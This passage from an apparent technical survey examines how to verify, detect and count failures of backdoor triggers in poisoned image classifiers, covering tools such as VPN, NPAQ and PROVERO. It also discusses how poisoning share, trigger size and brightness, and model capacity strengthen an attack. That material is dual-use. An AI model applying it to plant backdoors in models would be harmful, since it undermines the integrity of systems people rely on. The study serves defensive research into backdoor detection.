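| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | Between one pixel and all pixels, around a given photo | 150,528 | 138 million |

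The tools did not necessarily solve every problem on each network in the competition, but verifiers can clearly handle more than toy networks when the images may change only a little. Checks of a whole domain are less well tested. The researchers who proposed the control-system problems point out that most other benchmarks cover only a small disturbance around a data sample or part of the input space.

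A known trigger leaves almost the whole image free to vary. A free pixel's range is about 128 times as wide as that of a pixel that may change by only 1/255 in either direction, and the range of inputs to a first-layer unit grows by the same factor. When pixels change only slightly, many ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout, so the verifier can treat them as linear without splitting on them. Many more units can switch when the pixels are free.

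In the two-pixel model with $w = 3.1$, limiting $x_2$ to within 1/255 of 0.5 keeps the ReLU unit on and the margin between 1.78 and 1.82, so a proof is trivial. Over the full range of $x_2$, the unit switches and the property is false. Another VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark relies on the same effect. Its networks were rewritten so that more units can switch, to make them harder to verify without changing what they compute.

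Proofs can be difficult even when only a few pixels are free to change. In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that no change to any five pixels alters an image's label. Their method succeeded in 87.2% of the cases they tested on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier method. This is difficult partly because the five pixels can be anywhere, which gives about 2.4 trillion combinations in a 28 by 28 image. With a known trigger, the tester knows which pixels are free, but a 3 by 3 trigger leaves 775 free pixels in an image of that size.

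Better bounds may help. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that on several MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, its bounds alone outperformed strong verifiers that also split the problem into cases.

Rounding remains a weak point of such proofs, because many verifiers treat the model's arithmetic as exact while the model runs with rounded numbers. For this reason, the competition tightened its rules for violations in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted a violation that missed the property's conditions by a small tolerance. In a trigger test, that tolerance could let a trigger pixel differ slightly from its required value, so the image would no longer be a triggered input. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to meet its conditions exactly.

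### The known-trigger query on poisoned classifiers

None of the experiments described here used a gradient search or an exact verifier on a poisoned classifier with the trigger fixed and the other pixels free to vary. The benchmarks from Shriver and colleagues and from the 2025 competition contain no trojans. Sun and colleagues ran two exact verifiers, Marabou and nnenum, on poisoned classifiers, but they fixed the image and let the trigger vary.

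The digit classifiers that Sharma and colleagues used to test MLCheck would be a good place to start, because the images and networks are small. The MLCheck experiment left open whether the classifiers trained with 10,000 poisoned images have violations within the valid pixel range. A gradient search with clipping might find some. If it didn't, an exact verifier might prove that none exist, although it could run out of time with more than 90 free pixels.

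### When the trigger is unknown

A defender who does not know the trigger has to ask whether any trigger of a given size works on a whole set of images. This reverses the roles of the trigger and the image:

| | Known trigger | Unknown trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixels | The trigger | The rest of a given image |
| Free pixels | The rest of the image | A small patch |
| The verifier looks for | A label other than the target | The target label |
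| A counterexample is | An image on which the attack fails | A patch that works on this image |
| "Unsat" means | The trigger always works | No patch at this position works on this image |

In a test of a known trigger, a "counterexample" is therefore a violation, which is bad for the attacker, but in a search for unknown triggers it is a candidate trigger, which is bad for the defender.

Wurm proved that the unknown-trigger question is harder overall, but each of its queries is much smaller, with nine free pixels instead of 775 for a 3 by 3 patch.

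Sun and colleagues' method, VPN, takes one test image at a time and tries every combination of patch position and target label. For their 24 by 24 digits and a 3 by 3 patch, there are 484 positions and 4,840 combinations per image. When the verifier finds a patch that produces the target label, VPN stamps it on the other test images. If the patch fails on at most $k$ of them, VPN reports it as a trigger. Otherwise, VPN excludes those exact pixel values and runs the verifier again to look for others.

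If no patch works on an image, VPN counts that image as immune. A trigger that fails on at most $k$ images must work on at least one of any $k + 1$ images, so VPN reports that the network is free of poisoning once it has counted $k + 1$ immune images. This argument is sound, but the published algorithm also counts an image as immune when the search for patch values runs out of time, so the result is a proof only if none of the searches it relies on timed out. A search could well time out, because excluding one exact combination of values leaves nearly identical ones available.

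On two small poisoned digit networks, VPN found patches that worked on about 95% to 97% of test images. Some differed from the planted trigger in both position and pixel values. Sun and colleagues then tried the patches on two larger convolutional networks with the same planted trigger, with success rates of 39.9% to 81.1%. They suggest getting around the verifiers' size limits by training a small network on the same data, finding a trigger there and testing it on the large one.

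VPN also found a patch for a network trained on clean data. The patch worked for 57.3% of images on that network and 68.2% on another clean one. Finding a moderately successful trigger is therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

### Proving that a set of images has no common trigger

Pham and Sun analyse $K$ images together. For each patch position, they build one formula per image, all sharing the same nine unknown pixel values, and combine them to require that the target label score highest on every image. Each formula replaces the exact network with straight-line bounds on the neurons, a form of abstract interpretation. If the combined formula has no solution at any position, no trigger of that size works on all $K$ images. If it has a solution, that solution may exist only because the bounds are loose, so the program tests it as a trigger and, if it fails, uses optimisation to search for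 one that works.

Pham and Sun tried this on 51 digit networks trained on clean data, with a 3 by 3 patch and each of the ten target labels, for a total of 510 tasks. They used the first 100 test images, leaving out those that a network misclassified or already gave the target label. In 455 tasks, or 89%, the program proved that no trigger worked on all the remaining images. The largest fully connected network, with 1,024 neurons per layer, took about four hours to check.

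Each of these proofs also answers the known-trigger question for every 3 by 3 trigger at once. Whatever the trigger's values and position, at least one of the stamped images is a violation, so the attack property is false. But the proofs rule out only triggers that work on every image. A trigger with a 99% success rate would fail on at least one of 90 random images about 60% of the time, and the network could then pass the check despite having that trigger.

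To exclude imperfect triggers, Pham and Sun check many random sets of $K$ images. The reasoning is the same as for five images and a 90% success rate. If a trigger with success rate $\theta$ exists, the program's proofs succeed, on average, on at most a share $q = 1 - \theta^K$ of the sets. A clearly higher share is therefore strong evidence against such a trigger.

They use a sequential test, which decides after every draw whether to continue. After $n$ draws with $s$ successful proofs, it calculates

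$$R = \left(\frac{q - \delta}{q + \delta}\right)^{s} \left(\frac{1 - q + \delta}{1 - q - \delta}\right)^{n - s},$$

where $\delta$ is a small safety margin. With $\delta = 0.01$ and both error rates set to 1%, the test rules out the trigger when $R$ falls to 1/99 and gives up when $R$ rises to 99.

For $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$, each successful proof multiplies $R$ by about 0.952 and each failed one by about 1.034. The test therefore needs at least 95 draws, even if every proof succeeds. Pham and Sun's run for target label 0 took 95 draws, so the program must have proved every set. Their run for label 2 took 188 draws, which by the same formula means that about 55 proofs failed.

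| Success rate to exclude, $\theta$ | Images per set, $K$ | Proofs must succeed on more than | Fewest draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 41% | 95 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 150 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 67% | 155 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 89% | 206 |

Ruling out a trigger is often easier with larger sets, because the trigger has to work on more images, but larger sets require more draws. Pham and Sun got their best results with $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$. They tested six networks at these settings, and the program cleared three for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. At the other settings, many runs reached the time limit of two or ten hours.

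They also tested whether the program could recover a planted trigger. They trained 45 networks with 20% of the training images poisoned, using a white 3 by 3 square in a corner as the trigger. The program recovered the exact square for 33 of them, in 50 seconds on average. It did not run on the other 12, which either gave every image the target label or had a success rate below 80%. Poisoning 20% of the images therefore did not guarantee a working attack.

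The program succeeded on every network tested, but the test was easier than a defender's task. Pham and Sun kept only images on which the planted square worked, so they knew that one trigger worked on all of them. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot select images this way.

A defender may not know the trigger's shape either. Pham and Sun suggest using a square large enough to cover any likely trigger, which keeps a proof valid but makes an inconclusive result more likely.

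Newer verification tools could make such checks easier to run. The bounds that Pham and Sun used can be replaced with tighter ones. The competition's new file format for properties, released in 2026, can also describe several copies of a network in one problem, which the old format could not. A tester could use one copy for each of the $K$ images, apply the same unknown patch to all of them, and give the problem to any verifier that supports this feature.

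## On what share of triggered inputs does the trigger fail?

A gradient search or an exact verifier can show that the attack property is false, but one violation doesn't show how often the trigger fails. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) notes that when any verifier answers "sat", there may be one violation or a vast number. In the two-pixel model, the property is false for both $w = 3.1$ and $w = 3.26$, but violations are five times as common at 3.1. The violation share, the fraction of triggered inputs that are violations, measures this difference.

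Baluta and colleagues give an example with three black-or-white pixels, in which the trigger is $x_3 = 1$ and the target label is 0. Four inputs carry the trigger, and the original network gives label 0 to only one of them. After an attacker changes a single weight, two of the four get label 0. The attack property is false before and after the change, but the share of triggered inputs that violate it drops from 75% to 50%.

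### Exact counts by splitting the domain

If the classifier has few input variables, a tester can calculate the share exactly. The algorithm in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any inputs that violate the property and any that satisfy it. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. It stops when every region contains only violations or none. The violation share is the fraction of the original region covered by the all-violation regions.

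For the two-pixel model with $w = 3.1$, the first cut is at $x_2 = 0.5$. The lower half has no violations, so only the upper half needs another cut. After six cuts, the regions known to contain only violations cover 4.69% of the range and the one undecided region covers 1.56%, so the share is between 4.69% and 6.25%, and the true value is 5%.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also splits the domain, using the kind of bounds that verifiers calculate. But each cut divides only one pixel's range, and a digit image has about a hundred or more pixels, so the number of regions can become unmanageable.

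### Translating a network without changing the count

Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ, turns the network and the property into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. It works only on binarised networks, in which every weight is $+1$ or $-1$ and every hidden unit has two possible outputs. Engineers use such networks on devices with little memory. If the pixels are also black or white, the whole calculation uses only yes-or-no variables.

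In one of their examples, a hidden unit receives three pixels, each coded as $-1$ or $1$. The unit adds them up, subtracts 2, rescales the result with constants learned in training, and switches on if the final number is at least zero:

$$0.8\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2 + 0.37) + 2 \ge 0.$$

This simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge -0.87$. If we recode the pixels as 0 or 1, it becomes $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 1.065$. The sum is a whole number, so the unit switches on when at least two pixels are white. Every hidden unit in a binarised network reduces to a rule of this kind, so the formula needs no decimals.

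Turning these rules into a form that a solver accepts requires helper variables, which can make the count wrong. Baluta and colleagues show this with the rule $x_1 + x_3 \ge 2$. Only one input satisfies it, with both pixels white, but the standard translation has a helper variable that can then be either 0 or 1, which doubles the count. This would not matter to a tester looking for a single violation. NPAQ avoids the problem by counting distinct settings of the pixels and ignoring differences in the helper variables. Baluta and colleagues prove that this preserves the original number of solutions.

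### Estimating the count by random halving

Exact counting is intractable in general. Baluta and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard for binarised networks by turning any logical formula into such a network with the same number of solutions. An exact count would also show whether a formula has any solution, which is already hard to determine. Toda proved in 1989 that a single exact count would be enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of hard problems.

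NPAQ therefore estimates the count with a program called ApproxMC3, which works roughly as follows:

1. Pick a random set of pixels and add the condition that an odd number of them are white, or an even number.
2. Repeat this with other random sets. Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions.
3. When few enough solutions remain, list them all with a solver.
4. If $n$ solutions remain after $m$ conditions, estimate the total as $n \cdot 2^m$.
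5. Repeat the procedure with new random conditions and take the median estimate.

Without random conditions, a solver tends to return similar solutions, as Z3 did with the loan customers. Random conditions select solutions from across the domain, so the few that remain represent the rest fairly well.

The tester chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an allowed failure probability $\delta$. If $|R|$ is the true number of solutions and $r$ is the estimate, NPAQ guarantees that

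$$\Pr\left[\frac{|R|}{1+\varepsilon} \;\le\; r \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,|R|\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The estimate can be off by at most a given factor, so the allowed error shrinks with the count. An estimate of ten solutions is as accurate, in relative terms, as an estimate of a trillion, and a true count of zero gives an estimate of zero.

### The trojan study

Baluta and colleagues used 10 by 10 black-or-white images of digits, so their $2^{96}$ triggered inputs imply a trigger of four pixels. They adapted Liu and colleagues' method, choosing the hidden units at random and retraining the network with real clean images instead of synthetic ones. They do not report the poisoning level.

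The researchers trained 20 networks, one for each combination of four network shapes, with one to three hidden layers, and five target labels (0, 1, 4, 5 and 9). They saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, which gave 60 snapshots. NPAQ had 24 hours per snapshot to count the triggered inputs that received the target label. It finished 55 counts, and the five it did not finish were all for the largest shape.

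These are some of the results:

| Hidden units per layer | Target label | Epoch | Success on all triggered inputs | Success on triggered test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 70.31% | 74.20% |
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 12.11% | 61.85% |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 0.19% | 77.70% |
| 100, 50 | 0 | 30 | 8.40% | 76.30% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 4 | 30 | 0.82% | 82.47% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 30 | 25.39% | 11.96% |

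The 70.31% in the top row is the study's highest success rate over all triggered inputs, and it is close to the rate on test images. In the third row, the two rates differ by a factor of about 400. The trigger had a higher success rate over all triggered inputs than on test images in only four of the 55 counts.

More training often moved the two measures in opposite directions. NPAQ finished the counts at both epoch 10 and epoch 30 for 19 of the networks. Between those epochs, success on test images rose in 14 of these networks, and success on all triggered inputs fell in nine of those 14.

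Baluta and colleagues also checked whether the snapshot that did best of the three on test images also did best on the full domain. It did for only 10 of the 20 networks. Choosing snapshots at random would give six or seven matches, so success on test images was a poor guide to success on the full domain.

The attacks were weak. Their highest success rate on test images was 83.18%, well below the 95% that most backdoor researchers require. Every snapshot therefore had violations among its test images, which were enough to show that the attack property was false without a count. The study does not show how large the gap would be for a trigger that works on 99.9% of test images.

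It also has no counts for networks without a trojan, which makes the percentages harder to interpret. A network has to give every image some label, including images that look like nothing, and it may give those images one label more often than the others. Averaged over the finished counts, the trigger succeeded on 19.7% of all triggered inputs for target label 5 and 3.2% for target label 9, although the test-image averages were similar, at 44% and 50%. One possible reason is that these networks tended to label noise as 5 whether or not it carried the trigger. Repeating the counts with the same inputs on the networks before the attack would show how much of the success came from the trigger.

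### How precise the counts are

Baluta and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$ throughout their evaluation, except in an experiment that varied them. With these settings, each estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. For the estimate of 70.31%, the guarantee allows any true success share from 39.1% to 100%, since $1.8 \times 70.31\%$ is more than 100%, so the estimate alone can't rule out a trigger that always works.

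No other estimate in the study has this problem. The next highest is 42.97%, and $1.8 \times 42.97\%$ is 77.3%, so at least 22.7% of triggered inputs are violations. The guarantee is informative at the low end, where an estimate of 0.19% means the true success share is between about 0.11% and 0.34%, so the trigger failed on more than 99.6% of its inputs.

The same imprecision affects the comparison of snapshots. If each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8, the guarantee establishes which of two true counts is larger only when the estimates differ by a factor of more than $1.8^2 = 3.24$. The two highest counts differ by that much for only three of the 20 networks, so the guarantee does not cover most of the rankings behind the "10 of 20" result.

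The estimates are probably much more accurate than the guarantee requires. Baluta and colleagues ran three fairness counts at both $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the results differed by about 10% at most. If the trojan counts have errors of that size, most of the snapshot rankings would hold, and the trigger with the 70.31% estimate would fail on well over a fifth of its inputs. But the three fairness counts used formulas from one network trained on census data, so they are limited evidence about the trojan counts.

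A smaller $\varepsilon$ narrows the guaranteed range but makes counting slower. Reducing it from 0.8 to 0.1 made the three fairness counts take 11 to 26 times as long. To rule out a 100% success rate when the trigger succeeds on 99.9% of inputs, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.001.

Counting violations is better than counting only successes, which is what Baluta and colleagues did. The tester replaces the condition "the label is the target" with "the label is not the target" and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. If the violation share is one in a billion, an estimate with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ is still within a factor of 1.8 of the true share, and it shows that violations exist.

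NPAQ was also unnecessary for the shares Baluta and colleagues found, the lowest of which was 0.15%. A tester could draw 100,000 random images, stamp the trigger on each, and run the network. At a success share of 0.15%, about 150 images would get the target label, and the estimate would usually be within 16% of the true value. These networks have at most 53,010 parameters, so the runs would take seconds, whereas some of NPAQ's counts took more than 12 hours. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge that sampling works when the event is common enough. NPAQ's advantage is that its running time hardly depends on the size of the count, which would matter if the violation share were one in a trillion.

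### What failures on noise mean

These counts weight all $2^{96}$ inputs equally, and nearly all of the inputs look like noise. On average, half of the 96 free pixels are white, with a standard deviation of about five. A digit drawn on this grid might have 25 white pixels or fewer. Fewer than two in a million triggered inputs are that dark, and most of those are scattered dots, so a trigger could fail on every recognisable digit and still succeed on 99.999% of its inputs.

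In the network with 0.19% success on the full domain, the trigger still worked on 77.70% of test images, a fairly good result for an attacker who stamps it on real digits. A tester who judged that network by its high failure rate on noise would underestimate how dangerous it is.

Giving plausible images more weight would make the count more relevant. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, reports that this remains difficult because the available counting tools cannot handle such weighted formulas. Weighting the images would also require a formula for how plausible each one is.

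A simpler option is to count only images close to real digits. NPAQ can already limit a count to images that differ from a chosen one in at most $k$ pixels, and Baluta and colleagues used this limit to measure resistance to adversarial changes. A stamped digit with 96 free pixels has about 64.6 million such images when $k = 5$. A computer that does ten billion multiplications a second could run all of them through the largest of the four network shapes in about six minutes. This would give an exact violation share, without a solver, for images that mostly still look like digits.

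### PROVERO: is the share below a threshold?

Often a tester needs to know only whether failures are rarer than some limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that checks this. It requires only black-box access and a way to draw independent inputs, so it is not limited to binarised networks, and the inputs can come from any distribution. A tester could check a trigger on stamped photographs, random noise, or digits with a few changed pixels.

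The tester chooses a threshold $\theta$, a margin $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. If the true violation share $p$ is at most $\theta$, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $p$ is above $\theta + \eta$, it returns "no" with probability at least $1-\delta$. Either output is acceptable when $p$ is between these limits.

Estimating $p$ directly to the required precision takes about $12\ln(1/\delta)/\eta^2$ tests. For a threshold of $\theta = 0.1$, with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is more than 55 million. But if the true share is 0.3, a rough estimate is enough to show that it exceeds the threshold. PROVERO therefore starts with easier checks, for example whether the share is below 0.15 or above 0.25. If it is above 0.25, it is also above 0.1, and the search can stop. In this example, PROVERO needs 4,246 tests. If the easier checks are inconclusive,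 it moves the limits closer to $\theta$ and tries again.

To distinguish a share of at most $\theta_1$ from one above $\theta_2$, PROVERO uses

$$N = \frac{\big(\sqrt{3\theta_1} + \sqrt{2\theta_2}\big)^2}{(\theta_2 - \theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

tests. The formula shows why small thresholds are expensive. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a share of at most $\theta$ from one above $2\theta$, with $\delta = 0.01$. Then $N$ is about $64/\theta$:

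| Threshold | Tests for one comparison |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 640,000 |
| 0.0001% | 64 million |

A full run includes several comparisons and usually needs more tests than a single comparison. On VGG-16, the photograph classifier from the verification competition, PROVERO ran an average of about 658,000 tests with $\theta$ and $\eta$ both at 0.1%. At the reported speed of 0.003 seconds per test, that takes about 33 minutes. For a threshold of one in a million, even a single comparison would take more than two days. Baluta later derived an upper limit on the total number of tests. This limit grows with $1/\eta^2$, and Baluta called the analysis conservative.

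The rule of three needs far fewer tests than PROVERO, but it applies only when a run finds no violations. PROVERO also works when a run finds some, which suits a trigger known to be imperfect. Neither method can show that the violation share is zero.

One result suggests that the share of failures has some bearing on how hard a directed search for them will be. PROVERO measured how far an image could change before more than about 0.1% of the surrounding images received a wrong label. Across 38 networks, this distance had an average correlation of 0.858 with the smallest change at which PGD, a directed search, succeeded. The relationship isn't guaranteed, because a network can have one failure very close to an image and few others, or many failures that all lie farther away. The experiments also tested only adversarial changes to single images, with no trojan triggers.

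### Estimating very rare failures from the scores

If failures occur once in 100,000 inputs, plain sampling needs about ten million runs to estimate the rate within 10%, as *SCARCE* (2026) points out. A tester who can see the scores can do better by approaching the failures in stages. The method splits a small probability into larger ones, using a decreasing series of target margins $a_1 > a_2 > \dots > a_k > 0$:

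$$\Pr[m<0] = \Pr[m<a_1]\cdot\Pr[m<a_2 \mid m<a_1]\cdots\Pr[m<0 \mid m<a_k].$$

In the two-pixel model with $w = 3.26$, the 10% of triggered inputs with $x_2$ above 0.9 have a margin below 0.36. Of these, 10% have $x_2$ above 0.99 and are violations. Multiplying the two fractions gives the correct violation share of 1%, although neither step involves an event rarer than one in ten. With nine such steps, a tester could estimate a share of one in a billion.

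In a real network, the tester gets enough inputs for the next step by keeping those with the lowest margins, making small random changes to their free pixels, and discarding any change that raises the margin above the current level. Because the search follows the margin, it can miss violations in a small pocket surrounded by inputs with high margins. The early steps may discard everything near the pocket, which would make the estimate too low. Baluta and colleagues note that Webb and colleagues' earlier sampler for rare failures lacks the kind of guarantee that NPAQ provides.

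*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) applies Webb and colleagues' margin-based definition of failure to adversarial changes to images. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that approximate methods can understate the share of failures among inputs near an image, and uses exact statistical tests instead.

Much of the recent work concerns language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses staged estimation for harmful outputs with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. *SCARCE* learns from data a score for how close an input is to a failure, for cases such as jailbreaks that have no natural score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often an AI agent does something rare on a fixed input. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage. Staged estimation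 should be easier to apply to a known trigger, because the target margin already provides the score.

### Newer ways to count and bound

Some methods prove a limit on the share without sampling. They look for regions, described by linear inequalities, in which every input gets a chosen label, and add up the volumes. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) found regions covering 95.2% of the domain of a network with two inputs, which proved that the network gave the chosen output on at least 95% of it. For a trigger, such a proof would put an upper limit on the violation share. *PREMAP* (2024) developed the approach into a general framework.

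The 2023 study also tested adding noise or an adversarial patch to a given image. For noise of up to 0.08 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the regions reached the intended 75% coverage. For patches, where the rest of the image stays fixed, the number of regions rose sharply as a patch in the centre grew, but not for patches in the corners. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) handled patches of up to 6 by 6 pixels on 32 by 32 colour images, so at most 108 values were free. Fixing a known 3 by 3 trigger on the same images would leave 3,045 values free.

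The most direct successor to NPAQ's counting step is ApproxMC-BNN, from *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025). It handles the rules of a binarised network directly, without helper variables, which makes counting considerably more efficient. A companion program produces a certificate that a separate checker can use to confirm the count.

NPAQ's trojan study appears to be the only published count over all inputs that carry a trigger. The project page, *NPAQ*, offers the trojaned networks for download, and *NPAQ Benchmarks* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues) provides the formulas for three of the four network shapes. A tester could reverse the condition on the label to directly count violations, the triggered inputs that don't get the target label. These triggers are weak, so the count would mostly confirm what sampling can show. Direct counting would be more useful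 on a binarised network whose trigger works on every test image and every random sample, because it could still find violations too rare for either test to catch.

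## Why do violations become harder to find as poisoning gets heavier?

Every poisoned image satisfies the attack property, since it carries the trigger and has the target label. Sharma and colleagues write that adding more such images to the training set makes the attack more likely to succeed and violations harder to find. Their results with random testing fit this explanation, but they did not measure the share of inputs that violate the property, so the explanation is based on how training works.

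### From lower loss to fewer violations

For a poisoned image, the training loss depends on how far the target label is ahead of the others. With two labels and cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, the loss on one poisoned image is

$$L = \ln(1 + e^{-m}),$$

where $m$ is the target margin. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.049 at a margin of 3. It never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the margin even after the model gives the image the target label. A larger share of poisoned images gives them more weight in the average loss and makes this push stronger.

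In the two-pixel model, the trigger pixel is black in every clean image, so its weight $w$ affects only the poisoned images and no clean image resists the push. Suppose that training includes a common penalty on large weights, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, and that the second pixel is dark in all the poisoned images, which gives each of them a margin of $w - 0.1$. If the model's other numbers stay fixed and a share $\rho$ of the training images is poisoned, training chooses the $w$ that minimises

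$$\rho \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-(w-0.1)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\rho}{\lambda} = w\,\big(1 + e^{\,w-0.1}\big).$$

The right side rises with $w$, so heavier poisoning means a larger $w$. If $\lambda$ has the value that makes $w = 3.1$ at 10% poisoning, the rest follows:

| Poisoned share | $w$ | Loss on a poisoned image | Lowest margin on any triggered input | Violation share |
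|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.241 | −1.9 | 47.5% |
| 10% | 3.1 | 0.049 | −0.2 | 5% |
| 12.3% | 3.26 | 0.042 | −0.04 | 1% |
| 14.6% | 3.4 | 0.036 | 0.1 | none |

The link between poisoning and $w$ is only an illustration, and these percentages do not apply to real classifiers. The table does show that the training loss is a poor indicator of violations, since it hardly changes between 10% and 14.6% poisoning while the violations disappear altogether. The trigger pixel adds $w$ to the margin whatever the second pixel is, so the violations disappear even though they all have a bright second pixel and the poisoned images all have a dark one.

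Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed parts of this process in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, by tracking the loss of a deep network as it trained on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a picture blended faintly over the whole image, the loss on poisoned images fell faster the more of them there were. The network also less often learned a poisoned image in one epoch and got it wrong in the next. But with small patches of the BadNets kind, the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the trigger worked well in the end. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random changes usually made to training images interfere with such small patches.

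In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) multiplied the loss on the poisoned images by a factor that they raised from 0 to 1, which has much the same effect as gradually adding poisoned images. In linear classifiers, the weights grew as the factor rose. In a poisoned classifier that separated 7s from 1s, the weights were large in the bottom right corner, where the trigger was. These results are the closest real counterpart to the growth of $w$.

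### Trigger size, model capacity and training length

In the two-pixel model, only the ratio $\rho/\lambda$ matters, so halving the penalty strengthens the trigger as much as doubling the poisoned share. A larger trigger helps in the same way. If it has $k$ pixels, each needs only a weight of $w/k$ for the same total effect, and the penalty falls to $\tfrac{\lambda}{2k}w^2$. The condition becomes

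$$\frac{k\rho}{\lambda} = w\,\big(1 + e^{\,w-0.1}\big),$$

so a four-pixel trigger at 2.5% poisoning is as strong as a single pixel at 10%. Without any penalty, $w$ rises for as long as training continues, and doubling the poisoned share halves the time it takes to reach a given value.

Cinà and colleagues found the same tendencies in practice. Classifiers learned the trigger faster when it was larger or when regularisation was weaker, meaning that the model's complexity was less tightly limited, for example by a smaller penalty. With enough regularisation, some classifiers were accurate on clean images and hardly learned the trigger.

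They also fine-tuned two deep networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a trigger pattern that covers the whole image. The attack was meant to move every class to the next one, so it isn't a test of the attack property, but it shows how the factors combine:

| Network | Epochs | Success at 5% poisoning | Success at 15% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% |
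| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% |

At 5% poisoning, the larger network raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points, and the longer training raised it by about 10. At 15%, the larger network added only about 6 points and the longer training about 1.

The trigger's brightness and size also matter. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, put a square patch on CIFAR-10 images and found that raising its pixel values from 15 to 30, on a scale from 0 to 255, increased the attack's success rate from 87% to 99%. *RPP* (2026), a paper on finding poisoned images in training data, reports that it was hard to keep an attack's success rate high when the trigger was smaller and the poisoned share stayed the same.

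### Where the success rate levels off

Wu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the images poisoned. Without a defence, most attacks succeeded more often as the poisoned share rose. The choice of images to poison made a difference at 1% but very little at 10%.

Khan and Abusaqer provide numbers for heavier poisoning of simpler models. Besides digits, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of failures among roughly 1,800 triggered test images:

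| Images and model | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 26 | 20 | 21 |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Digits, random forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 60 | 21 | 24 |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| Clothing, random forest | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% removed many of the failures on clothing, but raising it from 10% to 20% did not reduce the number in any row. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small increases may be due to chance, but the linear models' failure counts clearly did not approach zero.

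Khan and Abusaqer's preprocessing may be part of the reason. For the linear models, they divide each pixel by its standard deviation across the training set. If a corner pixel is white in 5% of the images and black in the rest, its standard deviation is 0.22, so white and black are 4.6 units apart after rescaling. At 20%, the standard deviation is 0.4 and they are 2.5 units apart. The same weight gives the trigger just over half the effect, which could cancel the stronger influence of the additional poisoned images.

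The random forest's zeros cover only the test images, so they can't show whether violations elsewhere are still becoming rarer. Some attacks nearly always succeed with very little poisoning. *RPP* reports success rates above 95% with only 0.3% of the data poisoned, on datasets whose classes differ extremely in size. The 1,000 poisoned images in the MLCheck experiment were 1.6% of the training set, so the trigger may already have worked on nearly all test digits at that level. If so, random testing failed at 10,000 poisoned images mostly because the classifier's behavior changed on inputs unlike the test digits.

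It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned images or their share matters more. In the formula for the two-pixel model, the share matters because the penalty applies to an average loss. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number matters more for language models. Sharma and colleagues added poisoned images to the same 60,000 digits each time, so the number and the share rose together.

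### How much poisoning the theory requires

Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove limits on the error of a poisoned model in a problem with two classes. Let $r$ be the model's average error on the mixture of clean and poisoned images that it learned from. Its average error on triggered images is then at most

$$\frac{r}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{h}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The first term comes from the share $\rho$ of poisoned images in the mixture. If the model's average error on the whole mixture is $r$, its average error on poisoned images is at most $r/\rho$, which it reaches when all its errors are on those images. For $r = 0.1\%$, this limit is 10% when $\rho$ is 1% and 1% when $\rho$ is 10%. The corresponding limit for clean images is $r/(1-\rho)$, which rises as poisoning increases. The attacker therefore faces a trade-off between a reliable trigger and a model that still looks normal.

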